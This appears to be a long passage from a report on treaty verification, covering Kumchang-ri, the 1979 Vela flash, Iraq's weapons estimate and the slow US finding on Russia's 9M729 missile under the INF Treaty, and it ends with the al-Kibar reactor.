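The Agreed Framework of 1994, a deal between the United States and North Korea, froze the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors monitored these facilities while American intelligence searched for secret sites elsewhere, which Froscher considers much harder than monitoring a known site. By 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had concluded that a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri was a hidden nuclear plant. According to CNN (2013), DIA analysts pointed to roads typical of such plants and a hole they thought perfectly suited to a reactor. Analysts at the CIA and elsewhere were more sceptical, and one senior official could "easily see innocent explanations" for nearly everything on DIA's list.

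The New York Times reported the suspicion on 17 August 1998. Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, attributed the report to deliberate leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to sway the debate. Talks on access followed. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* records that North Korean officials first described the site as a food store and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. On 16 March 1999 they agreed to a visit, and a team of 14 was at the site from 20 to 22 May, spending most of that time underground.

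The Americans measured and filmed a large complex of empty tunnels, nearly all bare rock. The State Department's statement of 25 June, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), adds that there was no sign equipment had ever been installed there, and that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present". Negotiating access took seven of the ten months between the newspaper story and this verdict, and waiting for the visit took another two. The inspection took three days and the technical review about a month.

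North Korea benefited from the bargaining. Froscher describes 400,000 tons of US food aid as given in return for access, and NTI puts the total that followed at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Washington maintained its food aid was strictly humanitarian.

DIA was wrong about what the tunnels held. According to the technical findings summarised in FAS's *Kumchangni*, the layout did not suit a plutonium reactor and was poor for a reprocessing plant, though North Korea could have adapted it with substantial work. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second visit in May 2000 found the tunnels unchanged. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) identifies a probable test site for nuclear-weapon explosives one kilometre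 from the tunnels, visible in satellite images from 2010. This site is a separate facility and does not support the theory of a hidden reactor, but it illustrates how little an inspection can rule out beyond the place and day of the visit.

Froscher attributes the error to DIA's firm belief that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed, as the agency's director had told Congress in 1994. Someone that convinced will tend to think they have found the programme. DIA was working from the right-hand column of the table. A former official told CNN that the higher up DIA's briefers went, "the more they dropped the caveats" about what remained uncertain.

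Gary Samore, who handled non-proliferation at the White House, later said that urging his superiors to take the site seriously was the biggest mistake of his career as a civil servant. That seems too harsh. A request to visit is a modest step, and a one-in-three chance of a secret reactor would have justified it. The damage came from the certainty DIA attached to its claim and from the leak, which turned a question for North Korea into a public accusation.

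### The Vela flash

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits. A nuclear fireball flashes twice because its shock front becomes opaque as it expands, hides the hotter gas inside, and then clears. Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the second pulse lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. A natural event might match the brightness of such a flash or its change over time, but not both.

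At first most experts believed the Vela event of 22 September 1979 was a nuclear test. In October a CIA-sponsored panel found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion, and on 19 October Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, wrote that he would bet two to one on a test. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016), a collection of declassified papers, describes the search for corroborating evidence that followed. Air Force flights found no fallout, seismic records showed nothing useful, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm.

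Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT, which began work on 1 November. In May 1980 the panel reported that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. Garwin, who was on the panel, had changed his mind. In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, a memo to the CIA's director, Press (1980) gave three reasons: nobody had found persuasive corroboration, earlier Vela signals from harmless causes had shared some features of a nuclear flash, and this flash had oddities that earlier ones lacked. The most serious oddity was that the satellite's two light sensors gave inconsistent readings of the second pulse's brightness, which suggested a source close to the satellite, perhaps sunlit debris from a tiny meteoroid.

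Wright and De Geer think the panel misread this disagreement. The panel compared the flash with 12 known explosions, but its records of those explosions stopped at about the point where such differences usually appear. A French test in 1974 shows a similar divergence, but later in the pulse. Most debris from a meteoroid would also have flown away from the sensors' field of view. Other satellites did not detect the flash, but this is weak evidence against an explosion because the flash may have happened outside their view or under thick cloud.

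The missing second source of evidence may have existed from the start. The US Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound from 22 September 1979 and traced it to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, cited this work when he called the Ruina report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Almost forty years later, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) added evidence of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep that could have grazed under the fallout. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so investigators have to look for it within weeks.

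The evidence now favours a test, most likely an Israeli one, though no government has confirmed it. Burr and Cohen share that view but call the debate open. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2018) says that nearly all independent observers who have studied the case deride the panel's conclusion.

The Carter administration had good reason to prefer uncertainty. Carter had brokered peace between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and a finding against Israel could have obliged him to impose sanctions on it. In February 1980 he wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb, but his administration did nothing about it. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes this as a general hazard of verification, since officials may want to know less, even after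 the fact, when the knowledge would upset their diplomacy. If the confirmation stage has no deadline, they can keep delaying an unwelcome finding.

In his memo, Press urged the agencies to keep their sensors sensitive enough to produce occasional false alarms, because less sensitive ones would miss real explosions. This is still sound advice about when to start looking, but it only works if the government then demands more evidence before doing anything drastic.

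### Iraq and the standard of proof

In October 2002, about three weeks after senators asked for it, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate expressing high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear part. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and investigators then found no weapons of mass destruction.

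The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and American officers could not properly question him before the war. His account produced a great many reports, so counting reports would have overstated the number of independent sources.

Iraq's behaviour misled people as well. Koch and colleagues write of its "real and apparent" violations, and the real ones included years of obstructing inspectors. Obstruction has a high false alarm rate as a sign of concealment, because a proud or frightened government may obstruct inspectors when it has nothing left to hide. Even the inspectors read the record differently. Koch and colleagues note that the last head of the UN's first inspection commission stressed Iraq's noncompliance, his successor at the replacement commission stressed it less, and the head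 of the IAEA emphasised compliance.

The error changed what agencies have to show their own governments. A presidential commission that investigated the estimate warned in 2005, as Froscher recalls, that the United States knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many of its most dangerous adversaries. From 2007 a directive on analytic standards required American analysts to explain their uncertainty, describe the quality of their sources and consider alternatives. The agencies also became warier of being proved wrong. When North Korea agreed to readmit inspectors, the agencies revised an earlier assessment of its nuclear activities. One American diplomat, quoted in Chotiner's *North Korean Intelligence*, said "This may be preventative" and suspected that the agencies were protecting themselves before anyone could check.

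After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, political leaders also wanted stronger evidence before using force. In 2007 George W. Bush declined to bomb a reactor in Syria, in part because his agencies could not confirm that it belonged to a weapons programme. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the British parliament to support military action over Syria's use of chemical weapons, published an intelligence assessment to back the request, and lost the vote. He admitted in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Before 2003 a leader could often ask the public to trust a secret judgment, but governments that want support for force have since had to release evidence. This takes more time because they must declassify the evidence and decide which sources they can risk exposing.

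Some of this caution is justified. In spring 2005, US officials warned allies that North Korea might be about to test a nuclear bomb, and some claimed that satellite images showed a reviewing stand for watching the test. A press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum says that they had apparently misread inconclusive images, and that the CIA thought a test was unlikely any time soon. North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006.

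Doubting an accusation can also do harm. American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, but many people discounted the charge after similar claims about Iraq's weapons proved wrong. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant with rows of centrifuges. The visit confirmed that an enrichment programme existed, but not how advanced it had been in 2002.

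### Who decides what counts as adequate

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studied nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, argues that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Her book *The Politics of Verification* finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. No seismologist had derived either number, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, which applies Gallagher's work to AI. The two governments failed to agree, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

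Both sides of a dispute can use real technical uncertainty to support their case. For example, a state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that such a cavity would be easy to dig and keep secret, and they treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters assumed it would be hard and that a cheat would fear being caught. Both sides could cite physics, but it did not settle the disagreement.

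SIPRI's *The politics of verification* also called political problems the most serious ones in the 1980s, because political progress can reverse almost overnight, while a technical problem stays solved. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, still considers politics the primary obstacle. Uppsala University (2026) has scored treaties by how intensively they verify compliance, giving the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82 and the 1991 START treaty 58.69. Biological weapons are dangerous too, so harmlessness can't explain the gap. The analysis attributes such outliers to the politics of their negotiation.

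The standard is still not arbitrary, because technical evidence "constrains the plausible range", as Daley puts it. Instruments have detection limits, evasion costs money, and testers can measure false alarms. Suppose trials show that an indicator catches between 80% and 95% of violations and gives false alarms at between 5% and 15% of innocent sites. If the prior probability of a violation is 5%, one alarm raises it to between 22% and 50%. A minister may reasonably argue for either end of that range, but nobody who accepts the trials and the prior can call the alarm proof or dismiss it as noise.

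The decision rule separates technical arguments from political ones fairly well. Testing can establish how often an indicator is right, while governments must weigh the harm of a false accusation against that of a missed violation. The prior probability of a violation involves both kinds of argument, because it depends on past cases and on how much one government distrusts another. DIA's mistake at Kumchang-ri was largely about this prior, so better imagery would not have corrected it.

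Daley proposes that rival states test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden, using threats they have agreed to consider and publishing the range of uncertainty where they safely can. A determined opponent of a treaty could still invent doubts, but it would be harder to raise the same doubts again in every case. Scientists set a precedent by spending two decades working out methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks that is too long to wait for AI.

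## Why do governments take years to agree that a treaty has been broken?

Once analysts have worked out what a suspicious object does, their government still has to decide whether a treaty forbids it. At the end of 2011, American officials had their first indications that a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, breached the INF Treaty, but they did not announce a finding until late July 2014, 31 months later. They took no step aimed at the missile itself until December 2017, a year after Russia had deployed it. Russia caused some of the delay by disguising its tests, and the United States added to it by waiting for talks to work and having no response ready when they failed.

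### From the first test to the end of the treaty

A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, with an engine that runs all the way to the target. The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so ships and aircraft could still carry cruise missiles with those ranges. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement of November 2018, gives the fullest official history of Russia's 9M729 missile. Coats, who then oversaw all the US intelligence agencies, said Russia's Novator design bureau had probably begun secret work on the missile by the mid-2000s. Most of the later dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

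| Date | Event | Months since first US indications |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia begins developing the missile in secret | |
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests | |
| End of 2011 | US officials have their first indications of a violation | 0 |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Moscow | 17 |
| Late July 2014 | The State Department publishes a finding of violation | 31 |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests | 36–48 |
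| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 60 |
| 8 December 2017 | The United States announces military research and economic measures in response | 71 |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces withdrawal | 82 |
| 4 December 2018 | The United States declares a "material breach" and gives Russia 60 days | 83 |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives formal notice, and both sides suspend the treaty | 85 |
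| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends | 91 |

The United States took about 17 months to raise the matter with Russia, another 14 to publish a finding, and 40 more to announce measures against the missile. The decision to withdraw followed a little over ten months later. The remaining formalities took nine months, including the treaty's six-month notice period.

Some of these dates are less certain than others. The Arms Control Association takes the May 2013 date from the New York Times, while officials who testified in 2014 said only "2013". The deployment date also comes from press reports, though the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed in March 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile.

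The response lag depends on what counts as the first measure. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures tied to organisations that had developed or built the 9M729, and research on a US ground-launched missile. If those were the first measures, the lag was 71 months. But the Obama administration had told Congress in December 2015 that its extra military spending in Europe was partly a response to the violation. Counting that spending would cut the lag to four years at most.

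### How Washington reaches a finding

After the intelligence agencies report, a group of policy officials from several departments, the Verification and Compliance Analysis Working Group, decides whether a country has complied with a treaty, according to written answers in *One Year Later* (2016), the U.S. House of Representatives' record of a December 2015 hearing. The State Department then leads the drafting of the annual compliance report, which the law requires.

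A year earlier, a congresswoman had asked Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, why the finding had taken more than two years. Gottemoeller replied that intelligence agencies had supplied information and analysis, and diplomats had tried to clear the matter up with Russia (U.S. House of Representatives, *Russian Arms Control Cheating and the Administration's Responses*, 2015). After those talks had gone on for some time, the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies carried out the formal review. Starting the review in May 2013, alongside the talks, might have brought the finding forward by several months, but the review would have been unnecessary if Moscow had given an innocent explanation.

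*Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (Schneider, 2014) reports that by January 2014, unnamed officials were telling the New York Times there was "no question" that Russia's missile tests ran counter to the treaty. The administration had not yet made a formal determination, and did not publish one until July. Technical doubt probably does not explain those six months of delay.

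The reporting calendar can add to the delay. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (Kristensen, 2014) notes that the 2013 report used information up to December 2012 and contained no charge of an INF violation. The next edition covered the period to December 2013 and came out in late July 2014. Evidence that arrived in January 2013 would therefore not have appeared in a report for almost 19 months. The government could have announced a finding between editions, but it waited for the report.

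The legal work consists of turning the treaty's words into questions that can be answered with evidence, such as whether the missile launched from the ground, how far it could fly if it burned all its fuel, and whether the missiles in different tests were of the same type. The choice of terms also matters. Gottemoeller told the House that "violation" and "noncompliance" mean the same thing, but she distinguished both from "concerns", which the two sides might still settle in a treaty's own commission. At the same hearing, one chairman asked whether Russia was violating eight other treaties, and a colleague who went through the list with her counted five agreements in all.

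A finding of violation did not release the United States from its own obligations, so officials relied on the stronger charge of material breach. In the defence act for fiscal 2019, Congress took the view that Russia's testing and deployment had defeated the treaty's "object and purpose" and that the United States could therefore lawfully suspend it. Congress left the formal determination to the president.

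The Defense Department was responsible for judging the threat and preparing military options. In 2014 the Joint Staff assessed what would happen if Russia deployed the missile in Europe or Asia. Decisions about what to do next went to the White House. Obama wrote to Putin when the State Department published the finding, and Gottemoeller said that her superiors and the other departments would have to agree to any deadline for Russia.

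### Tests that looked legal

The treaty allowed each side to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from land, because a test range is a convenient place to collect data. The launcher had to be fixed in place, used only for tests and distinguishable from an operational one. A new cruise missile could therefore pass through the following combinations:

| Distance flown | Fixed test launcher | Mobile launcher |
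|---|---|---|
| Over 500 km | Allowed if the missile is for ships or aircraft | Banned |
| Under 500 km | Allowed | Allowed if the missile cannot fly farther |

According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as a permitted test, but together they showed that the missile could fly a banned distance from a mobile ground launcher. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it expected those tests to help hide the violation.

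To prove the charge, analysts had to show that the two series involved the same missile. Once they had, the treaty's strict terms applied. If one missile of a type had the banned range and was launched from the ground, every missile of that type counted as banned, and so did every launcher of the type that had fired it.

Measuring the range was also difficult. The treaty defines a cruise missile's range as the farthest it can fly before its fuel runs out, but these missiles can turn in flight and seldom use all their fuel in a test. According to the Congressional Research Service, one flight would rarely be enough to estimate the maximum. Analysts also need to know the missile's weight and how much fuel it carries. US inspectors might have helped, but their right to visit Russian missile sites under the treaty had expired in 2001. Gottemoeller wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that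 the lack of on-site inspections left the treaty vulnerable to violation.

Gottemoeller told Congress in 2015 that American officials had seen the tests begin in 2008 but at first had no reason to think the missile was ground-launched. A few weeks earlier, The Denver Post had quoted her as saying that Russia began testing "a ground-launched cruise missile" in 2008. She replied that the newspaper had put the information together incorrectly, because officials only later understood what they had seen. Her explanation fits the account Coats gave three years later, under an administration with no interest in protecting Obama's record.

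When the finding came out, Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, was puzzled that it had taken so long. He suggested that intelligence agencies had argued about the missile's range, or that the early flights had been short and a later one had exceeded the limit. Coats's account supports the idea that the evidence arrived in stages, but it puts the long flights first.

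The INF Treaty stated what it banned more clearly than this history suggests, but whether a Russian test broke it depended on facts that satellites cannot easily establish, such as whether Russia meant to put the missile on a ship. By contrast, US agencies quickly agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, because they could measure its distance from the border in a photograph. If the INF Treaty had banned every long missile flight from land, the first one would have been a violation, and Washington could have objected more than three years earlier. But both countries would have lost a cheap way to test their naval missiles.

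Russian officials had also given reasons for suspicion. Pifer (2014), in *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, traces their complaints about the treaty to 2005. They objected that China, Iran, Pakistan and others could build missiles that Russia could not. In 2007 Putin proposed opening the treaty to all countries, but no new state joined. The State Department's 2019 compliance report cites these overtures as context for the violation, according to Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. An analyst who took them seriously in 2008 would have thought cheating more likely from the start and might have examined the new missile more closely.

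### Secret evidence and Russian denials

The United States kept its evidence mostly secret, even after accusing Russia of a violation. The 2014 report did not name or describe the missile or give the dates of its tests. Pifer, a former US diplomat, had warned that the need to protect intelligence sources and methods would make it hard to persuade other countries. A congressman said in 2015 that Russia could deny everything and ask for more proof, and that each answer might reveal how the Americans knew. Coats later said that Russia had done this.

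American officials did share more in private. RFE/RL reported in 2015 that Russia called the American data unconvincing. By 2017, American officials had given Russia the internal Russian name for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that built the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of tests. Russian officials still claimed they could not tell which missile the Americans meant.

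Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty, saying that American armed drones were illegal cruise missiles, that target missiles for testing defences were prohibited, and that launchers at a missile defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. US officials rejected each charge and told Congress that the launchers lacked the fire control system and other equipment that a Tomahawk needs.

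The first change came in late November 2017, when Christopher Ford of the National Security Council staff publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Russia then admitted having such a missile but said its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

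In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. Washington refused, and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Russia still showed a launch canister to foreign military attachés, but American and other NATO officials stayed away. Russia said the missile was slightly longer than a permitted one because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system.

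Russia's second defence was weak. A flight of 480 kilometres doesn't prove that a missile can't fly farther, and a missile's canister doesn't reveal anything about its fuel. Russia also would not answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, even after the United States gave it details of them. Outsiders cannot check the American data because Washington has not published them, but all the NATO allies eventually accepted the accusation.

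Keeping the missile's name secret for 40 months after the finding let Russia avoid discussing the missile at all. Naming it sooner would have removed Russia's first excuse, but Russia had a second ready within days or weeks, and it worked just as well until the treaty ended.

### Other business with Moscow

Critics suspected that the US government was slow for political reasons. In December 2010 the Senate had approved New START, a treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for which Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator. News that Russia was cheating on another treaty could have led some senators to vote against New START. Two senators asked in February 2014 whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START.

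The administration answered that before the vote its intelligence agencies knew of no Russian activity inconsistent with the INF Treaty. If that is true, the vote cannot explain the delay, since the first indications came a year later. Someone in an intelligence agency may have had doubts earlier and not reported them to senior officials, but there is no public evidence of this.

The United States still had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Russia after 2010. It wanted further nuclear reductions, though Russia showed little interest. It needed Russian help to remove 1,300 tons of chemical weapons from Syria and to negotiate with Iran over its nuclear programme. The US government also depended on Russian RD-180 rocket engines to launch satellites.

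None of this proves that anyone held back the finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The United States published it four months after Russia annexed Crimea, when there was less cooperation with Russia left to protect. That timing is consistent with a political delay, but the annual report was due that summer anyway. Gottemoeller's statement that talks with Russia came before the formal review is more direct evidence of such a delay. The wish to save the treaty itself was the diplomatic aim that plainly slowed the finding.

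### No response on the shelf

A government that announces a violation has to say how it will respond, and in 2014 the United States had no good response. The Pentagon had no plans for a ground-launched missile of its own. Pifer told Congress that building one would take time and take money from other programmes, and that leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy as many missiles as it liked. He recommended staying in the treaty, briefing the countries within the missile's range and funding a small study of a new US missile.

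At the December 2014 hearing the chairman, Ted Poe, asked how long Russia would have to come back into compliance: "A month? A year? Ten years?" Gottemoeller said she could not tell him exactly. She pointed to the talks over Krasnoyarsk, which had taken years but succeeded. Five years of talks over a treaty on conventional forces in Europe had failed, and the United States eventually stopped carrying out its own obligations towards Russia. Brian McKeon of the Pentagon could not give a timetable either, but he outlined three kinds of military response to the 9M729: defences against cruise missiles, weapons to destroy the missiles before launch, and new strike weapons for US or allied forces.

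A year later the administration had made its response part of a wider effort to defend Europe. McKeon said that Russia's conduct in Ukraine and its new missile were parts of one problem. Mike Rogers, who chaired a House subcommittee on nuclear forces, objected that this would leave the INF violation without a response of its own. He had a point about deterring future cheating, since Russia could hardly tell which measures were a response to the missile and which to Crimea.

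Administration officials also had more reason to wait for proof because they expected the missile to do little military harm. Gottemoeller said she was puzzled that Russia wanted it, because Russia's existing weapons already covered the same targets. McKeon thought US forces could meet their needs with missiles on ships and aircraft.

The treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, but the United States did not call a meeting until October 2016, more than two years after the finding. Gottemoeller first said she preferred higher-level talks. She later said a meeting would be useless while Russia refused to acknowledge the missile, and complicated because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would also attend. The commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017 but made no progress.

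The Trump administration spent most of its first year reviewing the question. When it announced its measures in December 2017, it promised to drop them if Russia complied, and it still called the treaty a pillar of international security. Ten months later Trump said that the United States would leave, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's. On 4 December 2018, 45 days after that political decision, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the legal charge of material breach and set the deadline that Congress had wanted for four years (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*, 2018).

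Russia let the deadline pass. According to a White House statement (2019), diplomacy had lasted nearly six years and included more than 30 meetings. By then Russia had equipped several battalions with the missile. The violation ended in August 2019 only because the treaty banning the missile ended.

### Pressure from Congress

Congress can demand compliance findings but does not make them. In 2012 Representative Michael Turner wrote to the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence about Russia's conduct under the treaty. A Pentagon official promised more information in the next compliance report. Schneider complains that the report, published that August, did not mention the issues Turner had raised. In February 2014 three House committee chairmen wrote to Obama accusing Russia of a material breach.

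On 17 July 2014 a House subcommittee held a hearing under Iklé's old question, "After Detection—What?", published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2014). The finding of a violation followed less than two weeks later, but the hearing is unlikely to have caused it, because the State Department was already preparing that year's report. The administration had also kept Congress informed. Gottemoeller counted about 60 briefings, hearings and meetings on the missile by December 2015, most of them presumably held in private.

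Congress had a clearer influence on the response. It used the annual defence acts to demand a plan for resolving the dispute, then a plan for new military capabilities. The act for fiscal 2018 required the Pentagon to start a programme for a ground-launched missile and authorised $58 million for defences and other weapons against Russian missiles of this kind. An earlier House version would have ended the treaty's ban in US law once the president confirmed the violation, but the final act left that out. In late 2018, however, several senators proposed withholding money for new missiles until the administration had reported on its diplomacy and found an ally willing to host them.

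### Was the slow pace justified?

The best argument for taking time is that confident outsiders identified the wrong missile. Schneider wrote in February 2014 that the banned missile was "almost certainly" the R-500, which is fired from the Iskander launcher. He had gathered many Russian press reports that gave it a range of up to 3,000 kilometres, and Kristensen suspected the same system. US officials later said it was a different missile. Some critics also accused Russia of breaking the treaty with the RS-26, a ballistic missile, but it had flown about 5,800 kilometres in one test, beyond the range the treaty covered. The United States never called it a violation.

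If Washington had publicly accused Russia over the R-500, Moscow could have disproved the charge and used the mistake to discredit the next one. US agencies took only three weeks to produce their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which was wrong, and the consequences were much worse. Gottemoeller called a charge of violation "a very serious matter", and because the agencies were cautious in the Russian case, they did not have to withdraw their accusation.

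The United States also had reason to be patient because staying in the treaty kept Russia legally bound by it and avoided blame for ending the ban. Gottemoeller argued that withdrawal would "legalize the illegal actions" Russia was taking. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) defends Washington for choosing years of diplomacy over a rush to judgment.

Officials also hoped that Russia would quietly correct the problem, as it had partly done before. In December 1993 Russia let a missile leave the Votkinsk factory but refused to let American inspectors use all the procedures in the treaty. The United States found that this broke the rules. The two sides eventually agreed on a more limited way to scan the missile canisters. Schneider's complaint that this settlement was an amendment the Senate never approved is fair, but the settlement kept inspections going.

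Quiet correction works only if the violator is willing to comply. Gottemoeller raised the 9M729 with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they never acknowledged that it existed. About a dozen of those conversations took place between the finding in July 2014 and the hearing that December. By then another conversation must have seemed unlikely to succeed, yet Washington still set no deadline.

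Critics reply that Russia benefited from the delay. It finished testing the missile in 2015 and deployed it in December 2016. Testing was the stage it most needed to protect because, as the State Department told Congress, a country cannot rely on a missile that it has built in secret and never tested realistically. Coats believed that Russia had aimed to build the force quietly while keeping the United States bound by the treaty. The Obama administration claimed that exposing the missile had imposed "significant costs" and left Moscow less free to pursue it, but the deployment is strong evidence that this pressure did not deter Russia.

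A faster finding would probably still have left the United States with nothing to field when the first Russian unit received its weapons, because the main American measure was research on a new missile. Russia deployed its missile 60 months after the first American indications. Officials took 31 of those months to reach their finding, which left 29 to choose a response and put it into effect. Washington took 40 months to choose one. If officials had reached their finding immediately, at the end of 2011, and then taken the same 40 months to choose a response, they would have announced measures in the spring of 2015, 20 months before deployment but in the same year Russia completed its tests.

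## What does consulting allies add to the delay?

Consulting allies delays a response mainly when the accuser needs something from them before it can act, such as a vote in the Security Council, a trade ban or a base for its weapons. In 2007, Israel and the United States consulted for 12 weeks about a secret Syrian reactor. NATO took almost five years to agree that Russia's 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty, but this probably held up the response less than the talks about Syria did, because the United States had no response ready for most of those years.

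### What consultation consists of

Before officials can show evidence to an ally, their intelligence agencies have to clear it for release, and the agencies worry that a leak would reveal how they got it. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that linking Russia's two series of 9M729 tests required advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test. Russia could encrypt or change those signals if it learned that others were reading them. Agencies therefore prefer to share a conclusion without the data, so the ally has to take it on trust.

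Even the decision to brief allies can go to senior officials. A New York Times report, excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *US Disclosed to NATO that Russia is Testing New Missile*, says that a committee chaired by the deputy national security adviser decided that Rose Gottemoeller should tell NATO about the Russian tests. NATO as a body heard about them in a closed meeting on 17 January 2014, about two years after the first indications and eight months after Gottemoeller had raised the matter with Moscow.

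Allies with their own satellites or listening stations can then check the claim against what they have collected. They usually bargain over the response last, and they can fail to agree even when everyone accepts the evidence.

Governments accept this delay because they often cannot respond well alone. A state under sanctions can buy elsewhere unless other suppliers join the sanctions. In 2014 testimony published by Brookings, Pifer gave military reasons too. A new Russian missile would threaten Europe and Asia far more than the United States, so he wanted Washington to give Russia's neighbours enough information to complain to Moscow themselves. American missiles would be a serious answer only if Europe, Japan or South Korea agreed to host them, and NATO had barely managed to find bases for such weapons in the 1980s. An accuser also needs its allies to believe the charge, and after the mistake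 over Iraq's weapons they had more reason to ask for evidence.

### Al-Kibar: agreement on the facts, disagreement on the response

American agencies suspected nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria for years before they could identify what the two countries were building. Around 2005 they found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates, at a site they called al-Kibar. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the building had no visible cooling system or heavy power supply, and Syria had hidden its shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof.

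Israel supplied the missing evidence. Makovsky (2012) recounts in *The Silent Strike* that Israeli agents broke into the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief in early March 2007 and took about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed the inside of a reactor that closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon.

| Date in 2007 | Event | Days since Olmert saw the evidence |
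|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Israeli intelligence briefs Prime Minister Ehud Olmert | 0 |
| 18 April | Israel tells the US defence secretary | 41 |
| 17 June | President Bush meets his advisers to discuss the reactor | 101 |
| 19 June | Olmert asks Bush to destroy the reactor | 103 |
| 13 July | Bush tells Olmert that he prefers diplomacy | 127 |
| 6 September | Israel bombs the reactor | 182 |

Bush told his agencies that the matter had to stay secret and that they had to be sure. These demands conflict, since every extra expert who checks the evidence is another person who might leak it. CIA analysts matched windows, doors and holes in the Israeli photographs with American satellite images. Imagery specialists, Energy Department scientists and an outside expert also found the photographs convincing. A team assigned to challenge the conclusion decided that if the building was not a reactor,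 it was a fake one.

The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement* reports that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had helped Syria. They were much less sure what the reactor was for. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told Bush that it was part of a weapons programme and that his analysts could think of no other use for it. But they had found no plant to extract plutonium and no work on a warhead, so they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush felt he could not justify an attack on that basis. He proposed sending an envoy to demand that Syria dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members.

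Olmert refused because he feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. A public demand would also prompt Syria to bring in air defences. Some of Bush's officials shared the worry about stalling.

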